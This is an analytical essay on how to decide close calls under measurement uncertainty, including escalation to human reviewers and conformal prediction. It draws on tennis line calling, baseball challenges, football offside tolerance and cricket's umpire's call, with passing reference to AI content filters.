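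The standard version also assumes that the reviewer's accuracy doesn't change, although people get tired. Mou and colleagues therefore added a component that tracks the reviewer's recent performance. On an image-labelling task, they simulated an expert with the accuracy curve of a real annotator who got much worse late in the session. The combined accuracy of the model and expert rose from 90.4% under the standard method to 93.7%. On hate speech, with a simulated expert who declined steadily, it rose from 90.70% to 92.05%. The experts were mostly simulated, but the gains were about as large when the researchers replayed the recorded answers of three annotators, though the smallest gain could have been chance.

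A system that defers cases to a human reviewer can observe the reviewer only on those cases. If it stops deferring because the reviewer seems tired, it can't detect when the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. The designer first chooses a score for how badly an answer fits a case, such as one minus the probability that the model gives it. The designer computes this score for the correct answers to, say, 99 labelled cases that the model didn't train on. For a 90% guarantee, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of these scores. For a new case, the set includes every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off.

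The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference, its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90. The guarantee holds for any model, though a poor model will produce larger sets.

A filter with two possible answers can return "harmful", "harmless", both, or an empty set when neither fits. Returning both is a natural signal to escalate. But the 90% hit rate is an average over all cases, and it can be much lower among those the filter decides. Suppose the filter returns both answers for 600 of 1,000 requests. Those sets always include the right answer, so all 100 permitted misses can fall among the other 400, making a quarter of the filter's firm decisions wrong. The average can also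 hide failures on rare harms. If 1% of requests are harmful, a filter that always returns "harmless" has a 99% hit rate but misses every harmful request. Designers can calibrate separately for harmful and harmless cases if they have enough labelled examples of each.

Exchangeability fails when the inputs change. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on later data. The target hit rate was 90%, but the actual rate in the later data ranged from 12% to almost 100%, and was 22% or lower in three tasks. Standard tests for changed inputs flagged all eight tasks, so they couldn't be used to identify the ones that had failed. The models that failed tended to depend heavily on a single feature.

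Methods that repair the hit rate also make the sets larger. An adaptive method, which adjusts the cut-off as results come in, raised the hit rate in the three worst tasks by 48 to 72 percentage points. In one of those tasks, the sets then contained at least 74% of the 459 possible answers, too many to be of much use. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, also recovered some of the lost hit rate on image tasks, but with larger sets. In a filter with only two possible answers, larger sets mean that more cases are escalated.

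A system can also cause the change itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the guarantee can stop holding when an updated policy changes the data the system later receives. Filters are vulnerable to this because people reword blocked requests.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats R as fixed, but reviewers have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a language-model system with a limited supply of experts, in which the cost of deferring a case depends on how many are already waiting. If a queue raises R from 1 to 3 in the worked example, the range for a perfect reviewer shrinks to 0.03–0.40. The range for the reviewer who errs 20% of the time disappears, because that reviewer is worth at most 2.86, which is less than R. A fixed escalation threshold will therefore be wrong at busy times. Designers also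 have to decide what happens to a case while it waits. De Rooij and colleagues observe that in tuberculosis care, laboratory culture results often arrive after the doctor has had to choose.

The formula also works less well when harm is irreversible. Raising M to 10,000 lowers the blocking threshold without review to 0.0005, and the fallible reviewer is then worth asking only up to p = 0.0015. Above that, the system should block. But operators can hardly check probabilities this small, since they would have to label about 10,000 texts at p = 0.0005 to find five harmful ones. Expected cost also treats one catastrophe as equal to 10,000 minor harms, and many people would reject that trade. Unlike passing a request, holding it until someone has looked at it at least leaves both passing and blocking possible.

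The formula also adds up costs without regard to who bears them. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) notes that models are usually less accurate for some groups, and suggests that making no prediction for those groups may be better than making a poor one. Its examples include credit scoring and access to public benefits. But abstaining helps only if it leads to a good outcome. An applicant for benefits who gets no decision receives no money, just like one who is rejected, and if the undecided cases come mostly from one group, most of the delay falls on that group.

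People disagree about how bad one error is relative to another, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. de Rooij and colleagues compared estimates of how likely tuberculosis has to be before treatment is worthwhile. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of the drugs put the threshold at around 2–3%, while most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. Under the formula for the blocking threshold, the calculated figures imply that a missed case is 32 to 49 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, compared with one to four times for the physicians' figures. Regret may be one reason for the difference. In a study from Rwanda, adding the cost of treatment and the doctors' anticipated regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. *The threshold model revisited* suggests that differences in personal thresholds explain part of the large variation in medical practice.

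An automated system replaces these personal thresholds with one, so whoever sets the costs has a lot of power. In the worked example, the wrongly blocked user bears the loss B, while the operator pays R for review. An operator who values the user's loss at 1 instead of 5 will conclude that review is never worthwhile and that the system should block every case with more than a 1% chance of harm. When people can't agree on the costs, designers can cap the share of harmful cases left undecided and, separately, the share of harmless ones, as in a method from *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). Setting the caps also requires value judgments, but they are easier to debate in public than the cost of a missed harm.

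### Drawing lots and replaying the event

Collins and Evans listed a random draw and a replayed point among the possible rules for close line calls. On cost alone, a coin toss is a poor choice, because its expected cost is the average of those of passing and blocking and so can never be below the lower of the two. For Nadal's ball in 2007, a coin toss would have been wrong half the time, compared with 41% for the reading. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (2016) shows that when an error costs 1, a coin toss is equivalent to abstaining at a cost of one half, and that once a system can abstain, randomizing its remaining answers is no longer optimal.

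A coin toss can still be fair in a way that following the system's reading is not, because it gives both sides the same chance and no one can blame a hidden bias. This fairness matters most when the two possible errors are equally harmful and p is close to one half, as in tennis, where a coin toss is only slightly less accurate than the reading. It matters least in a filter, where someone who can submit a forbidden request five times has a 97% chance of getting it past a coin toss at least once. Randomness is more useful for choosing extra cases for people to check, since this reveals errors that the system makes with high confidence.

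Replaying the event is also a kind of draw, weighted by skill. Let p be the chance that the ball was in, and q the chance that the player who hit it wins the replayed point. The point then goes to the player who deserved it with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The chance that a replay gives the right result can never exceed the larger of p and 1 − p, which is the accuracy of following the reading. With p = 0.59 and q = 0.6, a replay gives the right result 52% of the time. Players may still prefer a replay because it lets them decide the point by playing.

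Unlike a second measurement, replaying a point gives no new information about where the first ball landed, because it creates a new event. A replay also requires an event that people can repeat with little expense or harm, which rules out most medical decisions. Resubmitting the same text to an AI filter will usually produce the same score, and inviting people to reword it gives an attacker another attempt.

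## Letting the machine's reading stand: tennis and baseball

The simplest rule for a close case is OIML's simple acceptance, under which the system follows the reading however close it is to the limit. When the two possible errors are equally bad and there is no reviewer, this rule also does the least harm on average, because it always picks the answer that the reading makes more likely. In sport the two errors are about equally bad, because a wrong call in either direction takes a point from one side and gives it to the other. Professional tennis and Major League Baseball both use the rule, in different ways.

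### Live calling in tennis

In 2007, people called the lines at Wimbledon, and Hawk-Eye decided only the calls that players challenged. Under live electronic line calling, cameras track every ball and the system announces "out" or "fault". There are no line judges and no challenges, so the system's first call is final. The chair umpire stays on court but may not overrule it.

According to *No ELC at Roland Garros?* (2026), live calling is now mandatory at all men's and women's tour events above the 250 level, the lowest tier of the main tours. The four Grand Slam tournaments decide for themselves whether to use it. The Australian Open switched in 2021 and Wimbledon in 2025. Dickson (2026), in *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls*, describes how red lights on the net posts also signalled out and fault calls in two stadiums at the 2026 US Open.

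### Baseball's challenge system

In baseball, a human umpire still makes the first call. If the batter doesn't swing and the pitch misses the strike zone, the umpire calls a "ball". Four balls let the batter walk to first base, and three strikes put the batter out. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call by immediately tapping their hat or helmet, without help from the bench. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system agrees with the umpire. The stadium screen shows an animation of the pitch, and NBC Sports explains that the final call has to match it.

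Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 a game, and 5,686 of them (54%) overturned the umpire's call, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. If major-league games have roughly 290 pitches, as games in the highest minor league do, players challenge about 1.5% of pitches, and the umpire's call stands on the rest, including close ones.

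Players can't carry unused challenges over to the next game, so teams will challenge many 50–50 calls when a game is tight, Defector (2026) points out. UmpScorecards, a website that grades umpires from tracking data, says in *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) that the challenge system appears to have no margin of error. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the system overturned calls by as little as a tenth of an inch in minor-league trials. After the first days of the 2026 season, ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026) noted that the system's stated error, about one-sixth of an inch, was larger than some of the margins by which it had overturned calls.

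The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that the umpire's call should have stood. When the system measures a pitch 0.1 inch from the edge of the zone, there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that it has put the pitch on the wrong side. If about 570 of the season's reversals, or a tenth, were that close, roughly 140 of them would have replaced a correct call with a wrong one, and 430 would have corrected a mistake.

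The umpire's original call is also evidence, but it's weak on pitches this close. Suppose umpires are right 55% of the time at that distance and their errors are unrelated to the system's. By Bayes' theorem, a disagreement then lowers the chance that the system is right from 75% to 71%, so its reading should still stand. The official's view could change the decision only when the reading is even closer to the edge. Hawk-Eye's reading of Nadal's ball in 2007 was about 59% likely to be right. If line judges get 60% of such balls right, a disagreement lowers that chance to 49%, and it hardly matters whether the rule favours the system or the official.

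### Why umpires get a buffer and players don't

Major League Baseball does use a margin when it grades its umpires. For about two decades, it counted any call on a pitch within 2 inches of either side of the zone's edge as correct. CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires* (2025) relays a report in The Athletic that a new agreement with the umpires' union cut the margin to three-quarters of an inch. FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 1* says a margin is necessary because calling balls and strikes is so difficult that umpires very rarely get through a game without a mistake.

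Nearly every umpire scores well with a wide buffer. Under the 2-inch version, the highest-graded umpire scored 98.5% and the lowest 96%, according to The Ringer (2026). Umpires got just over 88% of calls right in early 2025, according to tracking data cited by CBS Sports, the best start to a season since the data began in 2015. Much of the difference between these figures presumably comes from the buffer.

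The league can reasonably treat grades and challenges differently. The three-quarter-inch buffer in grading is 4.5 times the system's stated error, so it mainly allows for the limits of human eyesight. Grades measure how well an umpire did the job, and misjudging a fast pitch by half an inch isn't bad umpiring. A challenge has to award the pitch to one team or the other, and a buffer would give every close pitch to the team the umpire had already favoured.

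The system can overturn an umpire's call in front of a full stadium even though the league will later grade that call as correct, which is hard on umpires. Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026) relays complaints from some of them about a "near-impossible standard". The league could answer part of this complaint by telling spectators which reversals fell inside the league's grading buffer.

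### The case for the rule

Letting the reading stand is fast. A live tennis call takes no extra time, and baseball challenges averaged 13.8 seconds in the league's 2025 trials.

The rule is also consistent. Umpires tend to call a larger strike zone when the batter has three balls and no strikes, and a smaller one when he has two strikes and no balls, while the automated zone stays the same. Defector describes a game in April 2026 in which Kyle Schwarber of Philadelphia, with three balls and no strikes, challenged a strike call on a pitch above the zone. The system overturned the call, Schwarber walked, and he later scored the winning run.

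In his CBS Sports column, *Snyder's Soapbox*, Snyder rejects any buffer for challenges. He argues that the strike zone is a boundary that a pitch either touches or doesn't, and that the call should be correct even in the last inning of a World Series. He goes too far in saying that the technology can always tell whether the pitch touched it. A better argument against a buffer is that it changes which mistakes are common but has edges of its own, and some cases will always be close to them. If a reversal required a margin of 0.4 inches, the system would have to separate readings of 0.39 and 0.41 inches with the same cameras, and players would argue about those pitches instead.

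If the system's errors have no bias, a misread ball near the line is as likely to favour one player as the other. Over a season this roughly evens out, though a player can still lose a final on one wrong call. Baseball's version is less even than live calling in tennis because it relies on challenges, and some teams choose theirs better than others. By one estimate reported by the Associated Press, challenges gained Cincinnati a net 16.8 runs over the season and lost Cleveland 13.4.

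Supporters also hope that the rule will end arguments, but the record is mixed. Players can't dispute a live call with the umpire, and some now question the machine's accuracy instead. After Wimbledon introduced live calling in 2025, Emma Raducanu said that some calls had been "very wrong" and that she didn't trust the system. Sky Sports' *French Open will retain human line judges for 2026* (2025) also quotes Belinda Bencic, who said that most players she talked to had similar doubts, although questioning an electronic call made you feel "a little bit stupid". Their distrust doesn't prove that the calls were wrong, since players can't inspect the system's errors and have little except their own eyesight to judge it by.

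### The reading as the definition

The strongest defence of the rule is that the reading defines the right answer, an argument Collins and Evans considered for tennis. UmpScorecards has moved towards this view. Before 2026, it penalized umpires only for near-certain errors, because each umpire had discretion over the exact edge of the zone and there was no agreed standard for checking calls. It now uses the automated zone without a tolerance, because it regards the challenge system as "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". It estimates that dropping the tolerance means an extra 1.5 pitches in every 100 are counted as wrong calls.

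The strike zone has changed. The rule book still describes it by the batter's body, from the hollow beneath the kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. The automated zone runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, and the system checks it only in a flat plane above the middle of home plate. Defector compared Bryce Harper's automated zone with the one that tracking data gave for him in 2022 and found that the top had risen by about 0.3 inches and the bottom by about 0.2. Both shifts are larger than the system's stated error, so some of Harper's close pitches depend more on how the zone is defined than on how accurately the cameras track the ball.

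But this redefinition covers only the zone. A strike also depends on where the ball went, which the cameras still have to estimate. By publishing a margin of error, the league accepts that the ball has a true position and that the reading can be wrong about it. To complete the argument, the league would have to define a strike as any pitch that the system shows touching the zone. The reading would then be part of the definition of a strike, as the fall of a bail is part of the definition of a broken wicket in cricket.

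A league could adopt such a definition, though it would work less smoothly than the bails do, because everyone on the field can see a bail fall but nobody can see a computation. The definition would also need an exception for breakdowns. If the system showed a pitch a foot outside the zone as a strike, no league would want to count it. So the definition would have to refer to what a *working* system shows, and someone would need the power to decide that the system wasn't working. The definition could settle differences of a tenth of an inch, but the league would still need a check for large errors.

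Whether the argument works outside sport depends on what the threshold is for. A strike exists only under baseball's rules, so the league can redefine it, and nothing outside the game depends on where the ball passed. A hospital could define "low oxygen" as an oximeter reading below 88%, but a patient with a reading of 93% and a true saturation of 86% would still be short of oxygen. Working instructions for making a poison are equally dangerous whether a filter scores them 0.2 or 0.9. If designers define harm as a high score, they have no way to describe the filter's mistakes, even though those mistakes still hurt people.

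Some thresholds are partly conventional. A government chooses its speed limits, for example, and could define the offence as a radar reading above 107 km/h. That law would be clear, but the danger would still depend on the car's true speed, and drivers would have to stay under a limit on a reading they can't see.

### Ball marks on clay

On clay courts, the ball leaves a mark, which gives players a second source of evidence. The chair umpire can climb down and inspect the mark when humans call the lines, but may not use it to change a live electronic call. This has led to a series of disputes.

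At the Madrid tournament in 2026, the system called a serve by Zheng Qinwen in, for an ace. Her opponent, Elena Rybakina, pointed to a mark outside the line. The umpire declined to inspect it, saying she had to go with the electronic call, and Rybakina later spoke of a "stolen point". Luciano Darderi also asked for an inspection and didn't get one. Alexander Zverev stopped mid-rally because he thought a forehand by Terence Atmane had gone long, but the system made no call. Much the same had happened to him in Madrid in 2025. That spring, he and Aryna Sabalenka both photographed ball marks with their phones.

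A ball mark on clay is another measurement with its own errors, even though it looks like direct proof. *No ELC at Roland Garros?* describes the surface as loose, granular brick dust over soft clay, where every mark has a different and imprecise shape. A skidding ball stretches its mark, and a ball that clips the smooth line may leave a clear trace only in the clay beside it. Umpires sometimes inspect the wrong mark, as Mohamed Lahyani did when he awarded a point to Fabio Fognini in Rome.

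Close calls have gone against Zverev under both electronic and human line calling. In the fifth set of the 2024 French Open final, a line judge called Carlos Alcaraz's second serve out. The chair umpire inspected the mark and overruled the call. A television replay then showed the serve out, but by less than the technology's error of nearly 3 mm, so neither the mark nor the replay could settle the call. Alcaraz won the point and the title.

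Officials and commentators generally agree that electronic calling may be less accurate on clay than on other surfaces, so its grey zone there is probably wider. But a wider grey zone wouldn't explain the call on the Atmane forehand, which appeared to land well beyond the baseline. If the ball was that far out, the system failed, and the case for letting close readings stand doesn't apply. The tours could let umpires overrule the system only when a mark is clear of the line by more than the combined error of the mark and the cameras. This would interrupt matches more often, but the tours could limit the interruptions by giving each player a few requests. Zverev blamed a system fault in Madrid and still supports electronic calling.

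The French Open, which is played on clay, was the only Grand Slam tournament to keep human line judges for 2026. The line judges make the first call, and the chair umpire checks disputed marks when players ask. French Tennis Federation officials based the decision on pride in French umpiring and a wish to preserve the training system behind it, not on accuracy. Of the 404 match officials at the 2025 tournament, 284 were French. The federation's president, Gilles Moretton, suggested that it might reconsider if the players unanimously refused to play without the machine.

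### Disputes that aren't about close readings

Some calls look closer than they are. In January 2019, Manchester City cleared a shot off the goal line in a match against Liverpool. On television, the ball appeared to have gone in, but a goal counts only if the whole ball crosses the line, and the goal-line system measured it as 11.2 mm short. City won 2–1 and finished the season one point ahead of Liverpool. The system's average error was 3.6 mm, the same as the figure for Hawk-Eye in 2007. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the ball had fully crossed is about 0.6%, which puts the call outside any reasonable grey zone for camera error.

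However, the goal frame may shift by a centimetre during a match. The reading was probably right about the ball's position relative to the system's model of the goal, but it is less certain that the model matched the real goal to within 11 mm.

At Wimbledon in 2025, a dispute arose because the line-calling system gave no reading. It was off for a game in Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova's match against Sonay Kartal, and nobody noticed until a shot by Kartal landed clearly beyond the baseline without a call. An out call would have given Pavlyuchenkova a 5–4 lead in the set. Instead, the umpire stopped play and had the point replayed, and Kartal won the game. Pavlyuchenkova told the umpire that "they stole the game from me", although she went on to win the match.

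Replaying the point was a poor remedy, because the ball was clearly out and the right player wins a replayed point only half the time when the two are evenly matched. The umpire would have been more likely to get the call right by eye.

The outage went unnoticed because a live system announces only balls that are out. Silence normally means the ball was in, but a system that is off is also silent. Red lights for "out" have the same weakness, since an unlit light could mean that the ball was in or that the system is off. A separate signal that stays on while the cameras are tracking would let the umpire see a failure before the next point. The rules could then have a named official make the calls until the signal returns.

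## Giving the benefit of the doubt: football and cricket

Football and cricket use camera systems much like the one in tennis, but they don't always enforce a close reading. The Premier League, the top division of English football, gives the benefit of the doubt to attackers, who get a fixed 5 cm of leeway at offside whatever the officials on the pitch decided. Cricket gives it to the umpire, whose original decision stands unless the ball-tracking clearly contradicts it.

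### Five centimetres at offside

An attacker is in an offside position if, when a teammate plays the ball, any part of their body that can legally score is nearer to the goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender. A level attacker is onside. Officials therefore must establish when the ball was played and where two moving players were at that moment.

The league has used a semi-automated system for close offside calls since April 2025. According to the Premier League's *Semi-automated offside technology*, up to 30 cameras track the ball and up to 10,000 points on each player's body. Software suggests the moment of the kick and draws the offside line. The video assistant referee (VAR), an official who reviews footage during the match, then checks that the software has picked the right moment, players and body parts. The league expected the system to save about 30 seconds per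 close call.

The league kept what it calls "thicker" lines when it introduced the system. BBC's *Why VAR offside images are not always what they seem* puts the resulting tolerance at 5 cm and reports that every other competition decides offside to the millimetre. In OIML's terms, the league's tolerance is guarded rejection, because officials disallow a goal only when the attacker is ahead by more than the 5 cm guard band.

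On one weekend in November 2025, two goals stood under the 5 cm tolerance. On Saturday, Newcastle's Bruno Guimarães was just ahead of Manchester City's Rúben Dias in the build-up to Harvey Barnes's winning goal. On Sunday, Gabriel Gudmundsson's foot was within that margin before Lukas Nmecha scored Leeds United's opening goal against Aston Villa. Officials would presumably have disallowed both goals under the rule used elsewhere.

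The tolerance seems to remain in force for 2026–27. The Premier League (2026) handbook for the season keeps semi-automated offside, with hand-drawn lines as a back-up when players block the view of the ball. The handbook doesn't give the 5 cm figure, but its list of updates doesn't include a change to it.

People who want millimetre decisions argue that offside is offside. Others, the BBC reports, doubt that the technology is reliable enough to do without a margin. The frame rate gives the doubters some support. Several of the cameras record 100 frames per second. If an attacker runs forward at 7 metres per second while a defender steps out at 3, their relative position changes by 10 cm between frames. Using the frame nearest to the kick could then misstate that position by up to 5 cm. Ordinary broadcast cameras run at half the rate, which doubles the possible error to 10 cm. Software that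 estimates positions between frames can reduce this error, but the league doesn't say by how much in its explanation.

### Does a tolerance only move the edge?

The main criticism of a tolerance is that, like a buffer for baseball challenges, it has its own sharp cutoff. With a 5 cm tolerance, the call on an attacker measured at 5.1 cm ahead is as uncertain as the call on one measured at 0.1 cm ahead with no tolerance. If the standard uncertainty is 2 cm, there is a 52% chance that the first attacker was really more than 5 cm ahead, and the same chance that the second was really ahead.

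The criticism is correct, but it leaves out how the tolerance changes the mistakes officials make. The law still puts the offside line at zero, and an attacker measured at 5.1 cm ahead has a 99.5% probability of being past it, so a referee who disallows the goal is almost certainly applying the law correctly. Without the tolerance, a referee who disallows a goal on a reading of 0.1 cm is wrong nearly half the time.

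The same assumed uncertainty gives the chance that officials disallow a goal, depending on where the attacker really was:

| True position of the attacker | No tolerance | 5 cm tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm onside | 16% | less than 0.1% |
| Level (onside) | 50% | 0.6% |
| 2 cm offside | 84% | 7% |
| 5 cm offside | 99.4% | 50% |
| 7 cm offside | more than 99.9% | 84% |

Wrongly disallowed goals almost disappear, but many goals stand that the law would rule out, including nearly all of those in which the attacker was 2 cm offside. This is better only for people who think wrongly disallowing a goal is clearly worse than wrongly allowing one. Many football fans probably think so, since goals are rare and few spectators feel cheated by an offside too small for them to see.

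At the cut-off, the odds that the attacker was offside should equal the harm of a wrongly disallowed goal divided by the harm of a wrongly allowed one. With a standard uncertainty of 5 cm, a 5 cm tolerance implies that a wrongly disallowed goal is about 5 times as harmful as a wrongly allowed one. With an uncertainty of 3 cm, the same tolerance implies 20 times, and with 2 cm, 160 times. If the league keeps the tolerance at 5 cm while its cameras improve, it is in effect giving more and more weight to avoiding wrongly disallowed goals. A league that wants only to allow for measurement error should narrow the tolerance as the error shrinks.

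The league could also defend the 5 cm on other grounds, for instance that an advantage of a few centimetres is too small to punish. That would move the line itself, and the criticism would then apply in full. With a reading of 5.1 cm, the true distance would be almost as likely to fall below the new line as above it, so the new line would need its own guard band.

### Leg before wicket, step by step

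In cricket, a batter can be out leg before wicket (lbw) if the ball hits the batter's body, usually a leg, and would otherwise have hit the wicket. An umpire on the field decides first. The batter or the fielding captain then has 15 seconds to request a review by a third umpire, who can see replays and ball-tracking.

The game's world governing body, the ICC, sets out the procedure in its playing conditions for the 2026 Women's T20 World Cup. The third umpire first checks that the delivery was legal and that the ball didn't touch the bat. Hawk-Eye then supplies three results:

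1. **Pitching.** If the centre of the ball bounced outside the line of the wicket on the batter's leg side, the batter is not out.
2. **Impact.** The ball was "in line" if its centre was between the outer edges of the wicket when it struck the batter. If only part of the ball was inside, the result is "umpire's call".
3. **Wicket.** The system projects the path that the ball would have taken. If its centre would have passed inside the outline of the wicket, the result is "hitting". If only the edge of the ball would have touched, the result is again "umpire's call".

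To change "not out" to "out", the third umpire needs both "in line" and "hitting". To change "out" to "not out", one clear failure is enough: the ball bounced outside leg, struck the batter completely outside the line, or would have missed the wicket. (The impact rule differs when the batter made no genuine attempt to play the ball.) If the first two results are clear, the projected path has these consequences:

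| Projected path | Umpire said "out" | Umpire said "not out" |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the ball hits the wicket | Out | Out |
| Only the edge of the ball hits | Out | Not out |
| Ball misses | Not out | Not out |

Identical ball tracks can lead to opposite verdicts because of the middle row. A review that fails only because of umpire's call doesn't count against the team's limit, which in that tournament was two unsuccessful reviews per innings.

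A further condition covers long projections. If the ball struck the batter 3 metres or more from the wicket, a "not out" stands even when the result is "hitting". It also stands between 2.5 and 3 metres if the ball had travelled less than 40 cm since bouncing, because the cameras then have little of its path to project from. *Umpire's Call explained* gives the example of a ball from Maheesh Theekshana that struck Aaron Finch 290 cm from the stumps. If it had struck him 10 cm farther from the stumps, the 3-metre condition would have applied.

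The distance condition protects only "not out" decisions. If the umpire gives a batter out when the ball hit them 3.2 metres from the stumps, and the projection shows it narrowly missing, the third umpire still reverses the decision, although the projection is no more reliable when it shows a miss than when it shows a hit.

These rules are current. The ICC updated its playing conditions on 1 October 2026 (Tripathi, *Key changes across formats with new ICC Playing Conditions*, 2026), but the changes listed in *Pink ball trial in day Tests, time-wasting penalties* (IANS, 2026) don't affect umpire's call. English domestic cricket uses the same half-ball test and distance conditions, though most teams get only one unsuccessful review per innings (ECB, *Decision Review System*, 2026).

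### When opposite verdicts make sense

A projected path is an estimate, so two balls with the same projection may have been heading for slightly different places. The umpire's decision is some evidence of where the ball was heading, and Bayes' theorem shows how much weight that evidence can have.

Suppose the projection has a standard uncertainty of 5 mm, and that umpires judge balls this close correctly three times out of four, with errors unrelated to the system's. If the projection shows the ball overlapping the wicket by 2.5 mm, there is a 69% chance that it would have hit. An umpire's "out" raises that to 87%, while a "not out" lowers it to 43%, so the best guess matches the umpire's decision in either case.

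But umpire's call covers much larger overlaps. A men's cricket ball has a radius of about 36 mm, so umpire's call applies from a bare touch up to an overlap of 36 mm. At an overlap of 10 mm, the probability that the ball would have hit is 93%, even if the umpire said "not out". On these assumptions, the umpire's opinion should change the verdict only when the overlap is less than 3.4 mm.

Hawkins's 2006 figures for the uncertainty were 5 mm for most balls and 20 mm for those that struck the batter soon after bouncing. If both are standard uncertainties and the zone is meant to cover tracking error, it is far too wide for most balls. It is about right for the difficult ones, since an uncertainty of 20 mm leaves a 5% chance of a wrong reading at 33 mm.

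The zone does not extend outside the wicket's edge. If the umpire said "out" and the projection shows the ball passing 2 mm wide, the same assumptions make it 61% likely that the ball would have hit, yet the third umpire has to reverse the decision. Date's *Television killed the umpiring star* describes a similar case from the 2011 World Cup semi-final. Ian Gould gave Sachin Tendulkar out, the projection showed the ball narrowly missing leg stump, and Tendulkar batted on. Cricket's rule therefore combines deference to the umpire with a preference for the batter, since it gives a narrow "not out" 36 mm of protection and a narrow "out" none.

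### Two accounts of why umpire's call exists

The ICC reviewed umpire's call in 2021 and kept it. The Quint's *ICC Makes Changes to LBW Reviews, Umpire's Call to Remain* quotes Anil Kumble, who chaired the ICC's cricket committee, as saying that reviews were meant to correct clear errors while preserving the umpire's role, "bearing in mind the element of prediction involved with the technology". Telangana Today's *ICC's Cricket Committee set to back contentious 'umpire's call' rule* reports a similar reason, that ball-tracking would not be 100% correct.

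Hawkins, Hawk-Eye's founder, gives a different account of the zone's origin. According to Wisden, he recalled that David Richardson, who was introducing reviews at the ICC, faced umpires who didn't want the system to show they were wrong. The ICC therefore based the original zone on the margin it already used to grade umpires' lbw decisions, which made reviews more acceptable to them. Hawkins also said the ICC wanted to preserve "the fabric of the game", because umpires had traditionally given batters not out when the ball would only have clipped leg stump. He said the system is "a lot, lot more accurate" than the zone's width suggests.

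Hawkins has a commercial interest in that last claim, but the rule fits his account. Prediction error can explain why pitching has no umpire's call, since the cameras see the bounce, but not why impact has one, since the cameras also follow the ball to the batter's pad. A zone meant to cover prediction error should also widen as the remaining distance grows, but this one is half a ball wide at every distance until the 2.5-metre and 3-metre conditions apply.

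The ICC has also changed the zone for reasons other than tracking error. Until 2016, half the ball had to be inside the centre of an outer stump. The ICC then moved that boundary to the stump's outer edge, which narrowed the zone at the sides from about 55 mm to 36 mm. In 2021 it raised the upper boundary by half an inch, to the top of the bails, so that the margin would be the same for height and width.

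The accounts are compatible if Kumble was explaining why the ICC keeps the rule and Hawkins where it came from. Baseball uses a similar margin when grading umpires but not when deciding challenges. Cricket built its review rule around such a margin, so the rule favours the umpire's call even where the camera evidence leaves little doubt.

### The players' objections

Virat Kohli, then India's captain, said in 2021 that umpire's call was "creating a lot of confusion". According to *Umpire's call upheld as ICC makes DRS tweaks*, he wanted batters to be out if any part of the ball was hitting the stumps. Kumar Sangakkara of Sri Lanka had called for the same change in 2016. England's captain, Ben Stokes, joined them in 2024 after an umpire's call went against his teammate Zak Crawley in Rajkot. A faulty graphic had shown the ball missing the stumps. "If the ball is hitting the stumps, it is hitting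 the stumps," Stokes said. In the next match, according to Wisden, umpire's call saved Stokes from being out.

Date replies that players mistake an estimate for a fact. In an lbw decision, the batter's leg stopped the ball, so no camera can confirm where it would have gone. In his view, a review should overturn only decisions that the evidence can refute. He compares the zone to the safety factor in a building, which engineers add for problems that their calculations leave out. For ball tracking, these might include uneven video quality or stadiums where cameras are hard to calibrate.

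Stokes is wrong about the outermost few millimetres of the zone, where the ball may well have missed. But he has the better argument for most balls that overlap by 2 or 3 cm, unless the tracking is much less accurate than Hawkins claims. Date's safety factor could justify a zone wider than the stated error, but he doesn't calculate how wide, and engineers choose a safety factor with some idea of the loads involved.

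Administrators also disagreed when the committee of the Marylebone Cricket Club, which writes the laws of cricket, discussed the question in 2021. *'Umpire's Call' in focus as part of laws debate* reports that some members thought viewers found it confusing that the same ball could be either out or not out, and wanted reviews to ignore the original decision. Others valued the human element and the benefit of the doubt that umpires had long given.

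Abolishing umpire's call would also give players more reason to use reviews for marginal appeals, though they already do so. Date reports ICC figures showing that players reviewed about one in four lbw decisions between April 2013 and March 2016, and that four out of five of those reviews failed. He asks why cricket would still need umpires on the field if a review disregarded their decisions. One answer is that umpires would still have to make the decisions that players don't review, which were about three-quarters of lbw decisions in that period.

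### "Right if not wrong"

In a 2008 paper on sports decision aids, Collins and Evans worried that viewers would take a virtual reconstruction to show exactly what had happened, and would come to expect technology to settle any disagreement. Collins has since argued for a rule he calls "right if not wrong", under which the on-field official's real-time decision stands unless a video assistant can quickly show that it was unambiguously wrong.

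He gives two reasons. First, people accepted umpires' mistakes when nobody had a better view, but once slow-motion replays gave television audiences one, obvious errors began to look like injustices. Technology should therefore correct the errors that viewers can see. Second, under "right if not wrong" professionals play by nearly the same rules as amateurs, whose matches have no cameras and leave the final word to the official.

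Collins applies this even where the cameras are probably right. When a fast tennis ball skids off the line and everyone sees it as out, he would call it out. He would also have given Liverpool the goal that the goal-line system ruled out by 11.2 mm in 2019, because on television it looked like a goal. (He warns readers that he supports Liverpool.) Here his two reasons go further than "right if not wrong" does. A reading more than three mean errors from the line is strong evidence, and a league that ignored it would choose the appearance of justice over a decision that is very probably correct.

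Whether a decision looks just also depends on what broadcasters show. A viewer who sees an animated ball hit the stumps may think "not out" is obviously unjust, which is close to what Kohli and Stokes said.

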